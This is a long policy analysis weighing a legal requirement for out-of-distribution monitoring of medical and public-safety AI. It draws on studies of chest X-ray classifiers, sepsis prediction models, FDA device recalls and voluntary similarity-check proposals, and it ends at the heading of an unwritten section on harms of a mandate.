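# Should out-of-distribution monitoring be required for AI in medicine, emergency management and public safety?

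## What it means for an input to lie outside an AI system's training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitoring automatically checks each input an AI system receives in use against the data that developers used to train and test the system. If the input looks too different, the monitor warns a person or withholds the system's answer. Much of the argument over whether the law should require this check in medicine, emergency management and public safety depends on what "too different" means.

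An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs markedly from the data on which developers trained and tested the model. Suppose developers train a tool to detect pneumonia and a handful of other findings on chest X-rays, using films of adults from a few hospitals, and find it accurate on more films from the same hospitals. A film of a four-year-old would be OOD for this tool. So would an adult's film from a new scanner whose maker supplied none of the training hospitals, or one from a familiar scanner that shows a disease absent from the training films. The tool will still return an answer for all three, in its usual format. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks for OOD detection, note that models often give such answers with high confidence even when they are entirely wrong.

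How much worse the answers get depends on the X-ray. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, adapted eight image models to about 12,000 adult chest X-rays and then tested them on children's. They measured AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with a given finding above a random one without it. Guessing scores 50%. The best models reached about 92% on adults and 78 to 80% on children. All 24 combinations of model and training method lost more than ten points, and one fell from 81% to 39%. The adult and child X-rays came from different datasets, so age may not explain the whole drop.

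The new scanner is a less clear case. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on films from one maker's machines and tested them on another's, after matching the two sets for patients' age and the share with pneumonia. In one direction the classifiers did substantially worse on the unfamiliar films, but when the makers were swapped, they did better on the unfamiliar films than on films from the maker they were trained on. A classifier can therefore be right about an OOD input, and even a perfect detector of unfamiliar films would flag some correct answers.

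The tool cannot identify the unseen disease because it has no label for it. At best, it reports a different abnormality.

### Changes in the inputs and changes in what they mean

If x is the film and y is the correct finding, then p(x) describes how often each kind of film arrives, and p(y|x) describes how likely each finding is given the film's appearance.

In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. The new scanner is an example, because it changes the texture of the image but the same signs still mean pneumonia. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines a semantic shift as one in which new classes appear and p(y|x) changes. A shadow that meant one of the known diseases at the training hospitals may now mean something else. The child's film combines both kinds of shift. Children differ from adults in anatomy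 and, as Inácio and colleagues point out, in how common each disease is and how several findings look on film.

This limits what any monitor can detect, because a check on the input can use only x. It can detect the new disease if the disease casts a shadow unlike anything in the training films, but not if it looks just like an ordinary pneumonia. In the extreme case, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls a concept shift, p(x) does not change at all, but the definition of a label does. For example, when doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis, some of the system's answers become wrong even though every film still looks familiar.

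Researchers disagree about whether a covariate shift should count as OOD. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents a detection method for photographs, reserves the term for new classes and treats a known object in unfamiliar light as in-distribution, because a classifier should be able to handle it. Gutbrod and colleagues disagree when it comes to medicine. Medical training data is often scarce or restricted for privacy, so a tool may well fail on shifted images, and detecting them can then do more good than trying to make the tool robust to them. Their view seems better for a safety rule, since a missed pneumonia harms the patient even if only p(x) has changed. They still distinguish between kinds of shift, calling data from a new scanner "covariate-shifted in-distribution", an unseen disease near-OOD, and an image of a different organ far-OOD. Far-OOD inputs are usually easy to detect.

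None of this specifies how much an input must differ to count as "markedly" different. Anthony and colleagues argue that nobody can draw an absolute boundary in advance, because doing so would assume that a perfect detector exists. In practice, developers set the boundary when they choose the test data and the cut-off.

### Outside the stated conditions, or in a gap inside them

Whether the developers meant the system to handle an input is a separate question. Hodge and colleagues distinguish inputs outside the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work, from inputs inside it that the training data covers poorly. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese road sign is outside the detector's domain, while a rare European sign is within it, but the model may not have learned the European sign because it appears in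 only a few training images.

For the chest X-ray tool, this distinction sorts the three films differently from the one between p(x) and p(y|x). If the instructions say "adults only", the child's film is outside the domain, and a simple rule that reads the patient's age from the file could stop it without a detector. The film from the new scanner is outside the domain if the tool is sold for two other named makes of scanner, but it falls in a gap inside the domain if the tool is sold for "digital chest radiographs". The file usually names the maker, but that may not be enough. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that PadChest, a large public collection of chest X-rays, records the manufacturer but omits the reconstruction algorithm, which can vary between devices of one make.

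The film with the unseen disease meets every stated condition. The patient is an adult, the scanner is approved, and no field in the file contains a warning. Anthony and colleagues make the same point about ink marks on photographs of skin, which degrade a classifier's performance but are not noted in the medical record. Only a check that examines the image itself might detect such inputs.

Such a check will also tend to miss failures on familiar inputs. If its training was flawed, a model can misread an input that closely resembles its training data. Hodge and colleagues count the regions where this happens as OOD with respect to the model, but most detectors look for unfamiliar inputs. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* (Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that looks for lymphoma in dogs' cell samples. An image with the usual resolution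 and brightness would pass the OOD check even if the diagnosis was unsafe. The paper reports a proposal to monitor for likely wrong predictions instead of unfamiliar inputs.

### Three safeguards that are easy to confuse

An input quality check tests whether an input is usable. For a chest film, *CXReasonAgent* (2026) lists several criteria: whether the patient had breathed in far enough (judged by counting the ribs above the diaphragm), whether the whole chest is in the frame, whether the patient stood straight, and which side the beam came from. All three of the problem films could pass, since a picture of a child's chest, for example, can be sharp and well centred.

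Before anyone uses the tool's answer, OOD monitoring checks whether the individual case resembles the training data. It is the only one of these safeguards meant to stop the tool's reading of this particular child from reaching a doctor without a warning.

Drift monitoring tracks whether inputs or results as a whole change over weeks or months. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes the usual method, a statistical test that compares the distribution of incoming images with that of a reference set. Such a test can detect changes that no single film reveals, such as a rise in the share of patients who have the disease. But one child among a thousand adults barely changes the statistics. If the hospital opens a children's ward, the test will detect the change, but only some time after the first children's films have been read.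 It may also not show what caused the change. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) argues that monitoring whether a tool's outputs agree with radiologists' reports can establish that performance has drifted, but cannot by itself distinguish a change in scanner settings from a change in the mix of patients.

Some of the confusion comes from the literature. Hodge and colleagues, for instance, require "OOD detection" to catch both single odd inputs and gradual shifts across many inputs. The dispute about a legal requirement concerns OOD monitoring of individual inputs. A hospital can have excellent quality checks and drift statistics and still have no way to detect when a particular input is out of distribution.

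### Scores, thresholds and the two error rates

A detector gives each input a number, called the detector score. Here, a higher score means a less familiar input, though some papers reverse the scale. Someone then sets a threshold, and the system flags every input whose score is above it. The detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that the system flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags.

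The scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs nearly always overlap, so lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also flags more familiar ones. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested a detector called ODIN on a model that recognises ten kinds of object in small photographs. With the threshold set for a false alarm rate of 5%, ODIN caught 96% of the unfamiliar images in one test set, 89% in another, and 49% in a third, which showed house numbers. With a lower threshold, it caught 83% of the house numbers, but the false alarm rate rose to 20%.

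The trade-off applies to any detector whose scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, even if it is one of the better detectors developed since ODIN or screens X-rays rather than photographs of house numbers. The detection rate also depends on the kind of unfamiliar input, as the range from 49% to 96% at a single threshold shows. A hospital has to pick one threshold without knowing which kinds of unfamiliar X-rays it will receive.

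To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC again, this time for the detector instead of the diagnostic model. It is now the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random familiar one:

AUROC = P(score of an OOD input > score of a familiar input)

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100% and a useless one 50%. A detector can score well on this measure and still miss many out-of-distribution inputs. ODIN's AUROC on the house numbers was 90%, but in the same test it missed half of them at a 5% false alarm rate.

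The other common figure is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR@95), but papers differ on which class they call positive.

- If familiar inputs are the positive class, the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs through, and FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that get through with them. It is a miss rate. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) states this convention outright.
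- If OOD inputs are the positive class, the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags along with them. It is a false alarm rate. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes the figure this way.

Suppose a vendor quotes an FPR@95 of 30% to a hospital that takes 200 ordinary chest films a day. This could mean that the detector misses 30% of strange films like those in the vendor's test when it is set to accept 95% of ordinary films, in which case the hospital should expect about 10 false alarms a day. It could also mean that the detector flags 30% of ordinary films when it is set to catch 95% of the strange ones, in which case the hospital should expect about 60. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found that papers which cite one another switch between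 the two definitions without saying so. Even careful work can be unclear about which it uses. Gutbrod and colleagues write that they treat OOD inputs as positive, yet they measure the false positive rate where 95% of familiar data is correctly classified. Taken literally, that would give 5% for every detector, so they presumably mean the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses.

Readers need to know the convention to interpret even the newest results. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs of things that belong to none of the 1,000 classes in a standard image dataset but that earlier annotators had mistaken for one of them. No combination of model and detector they tried had an FPR@95 below 51%. They count familiar images as positive, so every combination wrongly accepted more than half of the OOD images as familiar.

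### What can follow a flag

Someone must decide what the system should do when an input is flagged, and there are at least four options. The tool can show its answer with a warning ("this film differs from those on which the tool was tested"). It can abstain, withholding the answer and passing the film to a person. The hospital can let the answer stand but send the film to a second reader. Or the system can just log the event, which doesn't help the child being imaged but may show the developers, some months later, that their tool is repeatedly being used on children. Hodge and colleagues, who also consider vehicles and robots, add falling back to a safer mode with reduced performance, and retraining both the model and the detector.

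The response to a flagged input affects where a hospital can set the threshold. A needless log entry does almost no harm, so a hospital that only keeps a log can set the threshold low and accept many false alarms. A needless abstention withholds an answer that may have been correct, which Pacholec and colleagues list among the known limitations of OOD checks, and a needless second reading takes up a radiologist's time.

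## The case for requiring a check on every input

The case for making OOD monitoring compulsory comes down to six premises, though most supporters argue for only one or two of them.

1. Models fail more often on OOD inputs. For a check on single inputs to help, this must hold case by case: the patients whom a detector would flag must be the ones on whom the model does worse. A lower average at a new hospital is not enough.
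2. The failures carry no sign. The model's output, including any confidence figure, must look much the same whether or not the training data supports it.
3. The user cannot see the mismatch. A doctor who has the image, the patient and the product's documents must still be unable to tell that the case lies outside the training data.
4. Testing before release cannot cover every case. If makers merely test too little, a law could demand more tests instead.
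5. A check at the moment of use is feasible. Someone must be able to build one that catches enough failures at a bearable cost in money and false alarms, and the person who receives the warning must then do better than without it.
6. Makers underinvest in such checks because others bear the harm. Patients and hospitals must carry most of the cost of a wrong answer, and buyers must be unable to reward the makers who add a check.

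Without the claim about makers, the other premises show only that a check is worth having. Makers would then have enough reason to add one on their own, and a law would change little.

### Performance at new hospitals

In the classic study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 93.1% on new X-rays from those two places and 81.5% on X-rays from Indiana.

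Much of the drop seems to have come from the network's ability to use the hospital as a clue to pneumonia, rather than from the unfamiliarity of the films. About 34% of the Mount Sinai films showed pneumonia, against 1% of the NIH films. Zech and colleagues trained a network only to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the films. Ranking films for pneumonia by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 86%. The pneumonia network scored 80.5% on films from Mount Sinai alone and 73.3% on those from the NIH alone, so it ranked the Indiana films about as well as it ranked films from either of its home hospitals.

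The networks trained at a single hospital give cleaner evidence. The NIH network fell from 75.0% on NIH films to 69.5% on Mount Sinai films, and the Mount Sinai network fell from 80.2% on Mount Sinai films to 71.7% on NIH films. Neither did significantly worse on films from Indiana, but those included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

The Epic Sepsis Model is the other well-known case. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released it in 2018 to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an outside test that found an AUROC of 63%, according to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. The model caught a third of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its positive predictions were right.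 *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUROCs at other hospitals ranging from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%.

Epic has since released a second version, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems that had tuned it. The new version's AUROC ran from 82% to 92%, against 65% to 84% for the old one at the same sites. It is clearly better, but its performance still differs a good deal between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to alert staff at a score of 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

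All these figures are averages over whole hospitals. They do not show that the patients the model got wrong were the unfamiliar ones, and Wong and colleagues name other likely reasons for the old version's poor results, such as its use of antibiotics as a predictor. (A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already.)

A Dutch study comes closer to supporting the premise, because it gave every patient an OOD score. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) used the records of 44,837 patients at three hospitals to predict who would die or return to intensive care within a week of leaving it. They also trained autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and then rebuild the records of one hospital's patients. If an autoencoder rebuilds a new patient's record badly, that patient is probably unlike the ones it learned from, so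 the size of the error serves as the OOD score.

Every prediction model did worse on patients above the 99th percentile of this score. Below that, the academic hospital's own model got worse as the score rose, but the models from the two other hospitals stayed at a roughly constant, lower level. When the researchers left out heart-surgery patients, all the models performed about equally well. The premise therefore looks sound for the most unusual 1% of patients but doubtful for moderately unusual ones, whom a sensitive detector would also flag. The X-ray studies by Inácio and by Stammel and their colleagues are consistent with this, because every model lost accuracy on children but some classifiers did better on films from an unfamiliar scanner maker.

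### Failure without a sign

The same Dutch data show how a model can fail without any visible sign. Maasstad hospital in Rotterdam does no heart surgery, so its model was trained on no heart-surgery patients. It still gave each such patient at the academic hospital a risk of dying or coming back within a week. These risks averaged 6.0%, but the true rate was 2.2%. The predictions would not have looked odd to a doctor there, because the rate among all the academic hospital's patients was 5.9%.

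But the model from OLVG, an Amsterdam hospital that does a great deal of heart surgery, was even further off, predicting 8.5% for the same patients. Neither model gave any warning of its error, and only Maasstad's error involved a kind of patient missing from the training data. Dam and colleagues left the models uncalibrated on purpose, so a finished product might do better. There were good grounds for an OOD check to flag these patients for the Maasstad model, but much weaker grounds for the OLVG model, where a warning was needed more.

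Zech and colleagues found the same problem in X-rays when they compared each network's predicted probabilities with how often pneumonia occurred. If the two rise at the same rate, the slope is 1. For the Mount Sinai network on NIH films, the slope was 0.047, so large increases in predicted probability went with almost no increase in disease. For the NIH network on Mount Sinai films, it was 10.4. Both networks still produced ordinary-looking probabilities.

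In tumour classification, this could mislead a doctor about a single patient. Some tools identify a tumour's type from DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on its DNA, and report a score that doctors can read as confidence. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* (2026) warns that a tumour of a type absent from the training data may, in rare instances, still get a high score. A pathologist who has seen high scores prove correct hundreds of times has little reason to doubt this one. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* (2026) points out that models that predict a quantity or a survival time lack even the class probabilities that a detector for a classifier can start from.

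There is strong evidence that models can fail without any sign of error. It is much less clear how often this happens in daily hospital use, because people don't record failures they don't notice.

### What the user can see

A radiologist who sees that an image shows a child must also know that the AI tool was trained only on adults to recognise the mismatch, and makers often publish too little for anyone to tell. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the public records of all 903 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised and listed by August 2024. Even among the 505 devices with a reported clinical performance study, only 23% had results by age group and 29% by sex. The records for half of the 505 did not state the study's design.

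In *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, a US policy institute, Coleman (2026) suggests that device makers may word descriptions of their training data with competitors in mind, because the data is valuable property. Some may withhold the description altogether, because critics could use it to shame them over a lack of diversity.

A law could fix part of this without a monitor by requiring disclosure. If Maasstad's model carried the label "no heart-surgery patients in training data", any intensive care doctor could tell which patients the label applied to. But disclosure would not help with differences that people cannot perceive. Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, review studies in which networks inferred a patient's age, sex and race from a chest X-ray or estimated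 blood measurements from photographs of the retina. If a model relies on features like these, an image can differ from the training data in ways that no radiologist would notice. Coleman adds that a training set can include every demographic group and still contain images that look much alike, so a patient from a well-represented group may still be an outlier.

A doctor's suspicion of a mismatch helps only if the doctor acts on it. Lange, whose team published a framework for making medical models express uncertainty, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that disagreeing with a fluent system during a busy shift takes considerable mental effort. Lange therefore thinks the system, not the clinician, should be responsible for showing uncertainty.

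### The limits of testing before release

Hodge and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, argue that no amount of testing before release can be enough. Designers may not know all the conditions in which people will use a system, and some situations are too expensive or too dangerous to collect data on. Conditions also keep changing after release, so results from the design stage may not hold in use. Tests can also mislead. In the pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues followed good practice by testing their network on films it had never seen, but those films came from the same two hospitals, so the network could score better by recognising the hospital.

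Most of the US evidence on medical devices supports a different claim, that makers have not tested their devices enough. Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which requires a maker to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but not to run a clinical trial. Of the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues examined, 56% had a reported clinical performance study, 24% were recorded as having none, and the rest had no information either way. Only 12 devices had a randomised trial.

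A later count looks no better. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices on the US market by December 2025 to a registered trial. Those trials almost always excluded children. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices could be linked to a trial.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared devices to the agency's recall database and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. After adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty, devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Among recalled devices, those with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those validated on past data and 2.0 for those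 with a prospective trial. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

Neither study shows that untested devices break down when they meet unfamiliar patients. Windecker and colleagues mostly counted what the public record disclosed, and a missing study does not show that a device failed. Lee and colleagues had to rely on the causes that manufacturers gave, and sorted these into broad groups. The largest group, with 109 recalls, is "diagnostic or measurement errors". An OOD input could produce such an error, but so could a programming bug or a faulty sensor. Other recalls concerned physical or biochemical hazards, which have nothing to do with training data.

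The link between recalls and the lack of a clinical study looks weaker still in a follow-up on the same 903 devices, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which modelled the time until a recall. The raw recall rates were 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. In the full model, a typical device's estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost entirely. Hardware mattered far more. Devices that combined software with hardware had over four times the recall hazard of software alone, which is hard to explain by unfamiliar inputs.

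Devices with reported problems of use had about three times the recall hazard, though with a wide range of uncertainty. This is the closest these data come to a sign of OOD failure. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems may arise when people use a device in settings unlike the original ones, but that is conjecture, and the category also covers ordinary misuse. The recall data also cannot show that OOD failures are harmless, because manufacturers recall a device after someone notices a fault, and people tend not to notice OOD failures.

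Better testing would also be the natural remedy for a lack of testing. Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA require prospective evaluation, or issue clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. Windecker and colleagues want continued monitoring and regular re-evaluation. None of these measures involves checking individual inputs. Supporters of a check on every input need the York engineers' argument that tests will always miss some cases. That argument rests more on reasoning about open environments than on any count of devices.

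### Whether anyone can build the check

Dam and colleagues computed their out-of-distribution (OOD) score from the same routine records that fed the prediction model, so a hospital with such a model already has the data needed to compute the score. However, they used past data, and no doctor saw a warning.

Other developers make similar claims. TRUECAM's developers say their system, which makes AI for tissue slides more trustworthy, runs relatively fast and adds no substantial cost, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center. *AI's new prescription* (Shryock, 2026) describes a module from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that adds self-monitoring to existing clinical models and flags predictions whose certainty exceeds the evidence. If the law required a check, makers could therefore add one to products already on sale.

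Checking every input need not expose a manufacturer's trade secrets. Coleman proposes a check called Digital Similarity Analysis, which would compare each patient's image with a device's training and testing images before the doctor uses the device. The manufacturer would keep control of the training data, and the doctor would decide what to do about a very dissimilar image. The check is still a proposal, and although every patient would get a score, some scores may be poor.

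### Why makers might not add it unprompted

Abulibdeh and colleagues give the fullest account of makers' incentives. Medical AI start-ups live on short funding cycles, and their investors value milestones such as FDA clearance far more than evidence that patients benefit. Insurers' payment rules also reward clearance, whatever the outcomes for patients. A maker that runs a long trial pays for it and risks a bad result, with little reward in the short term.

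Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They think pressure from investors to launch quickly may be the reason, and call for further study. It may also be that these companies sell more units, or more of the hardware that manufacturers often recall.

All of this concerns trials and launch dates, so extending it to OOD monitoring is an inference, though a reasonable one. A hospital that cannot see how a tool behaves on unusual patients has no basis for paying more for one that handles them well. The check also has a commercial drawback for the vendor that a trial lacks, because after the sale it keeps showing the customer where the product may not work.

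The case for a legal duty depends most on the claim that people other than the maker bear the harm, and that claim has the least evidence behind it. Coleman notes that poor performance on new patients can bring litigation and erode clinicians' trust, which slows adoption. If these problems cost makers enough, they would add the check without a law. Nobody in this literature has measured how much makers spend on OOD checks or how much of the harm they pay for.

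### A duty or a recommendation

Most of these writers recommend checking every input, but few ask for any new legal duty, and none asks for a law that would require such a check. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), for example, recommends that models which help choose a heart drug should detect patients whose drug, dose, other illnesses or ethnicity is poorly represented in the training data. Coleman wants a voluntary check on each image before use, which is effectively OOD monitoring, though Coleman doesn't call it that.

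Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, argues that AI systems "must provide safeguards" when inputs differ from their training data, because otherwise they risk failing silently where reliability matters most. This requirement is part of what Kelly calls a professional and governance compact, which Kelly says does not define legal liability. Under the compact, the vendor promises that the system's uncertainty will rise on unfamiliar inputs, and the health system verifies this every year and after each update. A broken promise can lead to retraining or suspension.

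Five FDA staff members, Weng, Lin and colleagues (2025), also take up the problem in *First, Do No Harm*, which applies the old maxim of medical ethics to OOD data in medicine. It is a scientific journal article, so it places no obligation on manufacturers.

Monnerat comes closest to proposing a duty to check every input in *Can AI Say "I Don't Know" in Clinical Medicine?*, a comment on a 2026 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He asks whether appropriate behaviour under uncertainty should become a required endpoint when developers validate clinical AI. Developers would then have to show that their systems detect out-of-scope questions and missing data, and someone would have to define who reviews the flagged outputs and how fast. This would make the ability to abstain a condition of approval, but it would leave open how the system checks each input in use.

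Hodge and colleagues, the York engineers, argue that as systems take over work from people, they meet less predictable surroundings with less human supervision, so they need stronger assurance, and that OOD detection is a crucial part of it. They place the check in a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Someone must approve the safety case before deployment, and the operator must keep it valid afterwards. Since the safety case's claims hold only within the operational design domain, the system needs a way to detect when it has left that domain.

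Hodge and colleagues write about machines that sense and act, such as vehicles and medical robots. Their reasoning would extend to a drone that picks its own route over a flooded town, but it applies less directly to a tool that marks a shadow on an X-ray for a radiologist. In every deployment that Obuchowicz and colleagues describe, a physician still makes the final diagnosis. If the need for a check grows with autonomy, a legal duty should begin with systems that act before anyone reviews their output. The case for extending that duty to advisory tools depends on how much the reviewing doctor can see.

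## The case against a requirement

Most opponents of a legal duty accept that unfamiliar inputs can be dangerous. Some want monitoring but would leave its adoption to the market, some would put the effort into a different safeguard, and some expect a mandate to hurt the people it is meant to protect. These views are compatible. Coleman, who proposes checking every medical image before an AI device reads it, holds a version of all three.

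### A check that makers adopt by choice

Under Coleman's Digital Similarity Analysis (DSA), the hospital would upload the patient's scan to a secure server before the doctor runs the device. The device's maker or an outside vendor would operate the server, and software there would compare the scan with the images the maker used to train and test the device. The software would use general methods of comparing images, such as one that compares brightness and contrast and another that recognises the same shape at different sizes and angles. It would not copy the device's own way of extracting features, because that would expose trade secrets and require custom work for every product.

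The result is a composite score with four parts:

- the scan's similarity to the training images as a whole
- the share of training images that closely resemble it
- its similarity to the test images as a whole
- its similarity to the single closest test image

Coleman wants the test images to count for more than the training images. Each training image changes the model's parameters only slightly, by an amount that depends on settings outsiders don't know, such as how many times the maker ran through the data. The maker used the test images to check the device's performance. Suppose a scan of an unusually shaped chest resembles several hundred training images but no test images. The device may have learned from such chests, but nobody has checked that it reads them correctly, so the score should make a warning more likely.

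If the scan is very dissimilar, the doctor receives an alert and can skip the device, seek other confirmation of its output, or use the output with less confidence. An outlier result means only that images like this one were poorly represented when the maker trained or tested the device. Coleman says explicitly that it does not predict a failure.

Someone would still have to find by experiment how different a scan must be from the test images to justify an alert. Coleman suggests a pilot in the US Veterans Health Administration, which has 1,380 facilities. The design also has a gap, because the score measures only resemblance to the test images. A scan that closely matches a test image would score well even if the device had misread that image.

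Coleman gives several reasons for keeping DSA voluntary. It needs no legislation or grants and, in his view, no FDA approval, so it avoids the disputes that new rules attract. Makers would have reason to offer it anyway, because it could reassure hospitals considering a purchase, cost less than outside certification, and keep the training data private. He also thinks the obvious mandates are poorly suited to the problem. A certifier would need a large collection of labelled patient data, would judge the device at only one moment, and could not say whether it suits a particular patient. Requiring doctors to read a description of the training data would work only if they did so for every patient, and they often neglect drug labels.

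This conclusion fits the outlook of Coleman's employer, Paragon Health Institute. On its *Health Care AI* page, the institute lists "market-driven policies" and decentralised oversight among its aims and warns that "misregulation" will stifle adoption. The trade press describes the institute as conservative, and Fierce Healthcare's *Conservative think tank Paragon Health Institute launches AI policy arm* reports that several of its directors and advisers joined the second Trump administration to lead health policy. None of that refutes the argument, which depends on whether makers would adopt the check.

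The makers whose devices most need DSA may be the least likely to offer it voluntarily. A device trained on a narrow set of patients would set off the most alerts, so its maker has the most to lose. The voluntary scheme works only if hospitals notice that a device lacks a check, treat that as a bad sign and refuse to buy it. It would still fail if every product in a category lacked one.

### Measuring results, or looking for errors

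An alternative is to watch what happens to patients. In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, Coleman and Pencina (2025) focus mainly on devices that can give different outputs for the same input, either at once or as the device adapts over time. They would concentrate surveillance on those that could also cause serious harm. If a device's outputs shift as it analyses new data, hospitals would periodically rerun tests on the maker's original test data, less often if the results stay stable. If the variability comes from the program itself, hospitals would collect wrong outputs, safety events and signs of declining performance from their records. Hospitals with the same device would pool summary results in a registry that could alert the FDA, the maker and the hospitals themselves.

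Tracking outcomes is attractive because it picks up errors whatever their cause. It could have exposed the OLVG model's errors on heart-surgery patients in the Dutch intensive-care study, which a check for unfamiliar patients would probably have missed.

But it would have done so only after the fact, and only if someone had looked at those patients separately. Some outcomes also take a long time to appear, such as a cancer that a tool missed on a scan. Rerunning the maker's original tests cannot reveal problems with patients unlike those in the tests, although Coleman and Pencina would let hospitals add their own data. Coleman himself regards surveillance after release as complementary to DSA. Surveillance counts against a mandate only if hospitals and regulators lack the money or attention for both.

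Some researchers object more directly. They want every case checked but think unfamiliarity is the wrong thing to check for. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right. An ideal monitor would flag every input outside that set. They call this out-of-model-scope detection and treat OOD detection as a stand-in for it.

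A monitor that flags out-of-distribution inputs can flag correct answers and miss wrong ones. Guérin and colleagues took a network that classified 94% of a set of small photographs correctly and brightened the photographs in steps. Its accuracy fell to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. If a monitor flags every photograph at the first step, four out of five flags fall on correct answers. A fifth of the answers at that step are wrong, though, and they carry no warning if the monitor flags nothing until the second step.

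They also simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, which the network could not name, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most trials, all of them on familiar images. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones. The share of errors missed is likely to be higher in real use, because researchers include many unfamiliar images in such tests. In a hospital where nearly every patient is of a familiar kind, most of a model's errors could be on those patients.

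*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) questions whether common detectors find unfamiliar inputs. Many detectors rely on the features or confidence of the model they are meant to monitor, but a model learns only the features it needs for its own task. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to learn what separates a cat from a dog, and a standard detector based on its features distinguished dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 54%, barely better than chance. Detectors based on confidence can also mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones, because a model can be unsure about a familiar image that is ambiguous. Larger models and more training data did not remove these problems.

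This criticism only partly applies to DSA, because DSA compares the images themselves. It would still need a way to determine which differences matter. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most informative features raised a detector's AUROC by more than ten points on average, but that features chosen to suit one kind of unfamiliar image made the detector worse at detecting others.

These papers give strong reasons to oppose a law that names OOD detection as the goal, but only weak reasons to oppose requiring a monitor at all. Guérin and colleagues say that the same methods are used to detect OOD inputs and to catch model errors, and that only the way researchers evaluate them differs. A regulator could therefore accept their argument and grade monitors on the errors they catch. That may be hard in practice. Pacholec and colleagues list obstacles to reporting uncertainty in a clinic,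 including the lack of standard protocols, the difficulty of validating the estimates, and heavy demands on memory and computing power.

### How a mandate could do harm

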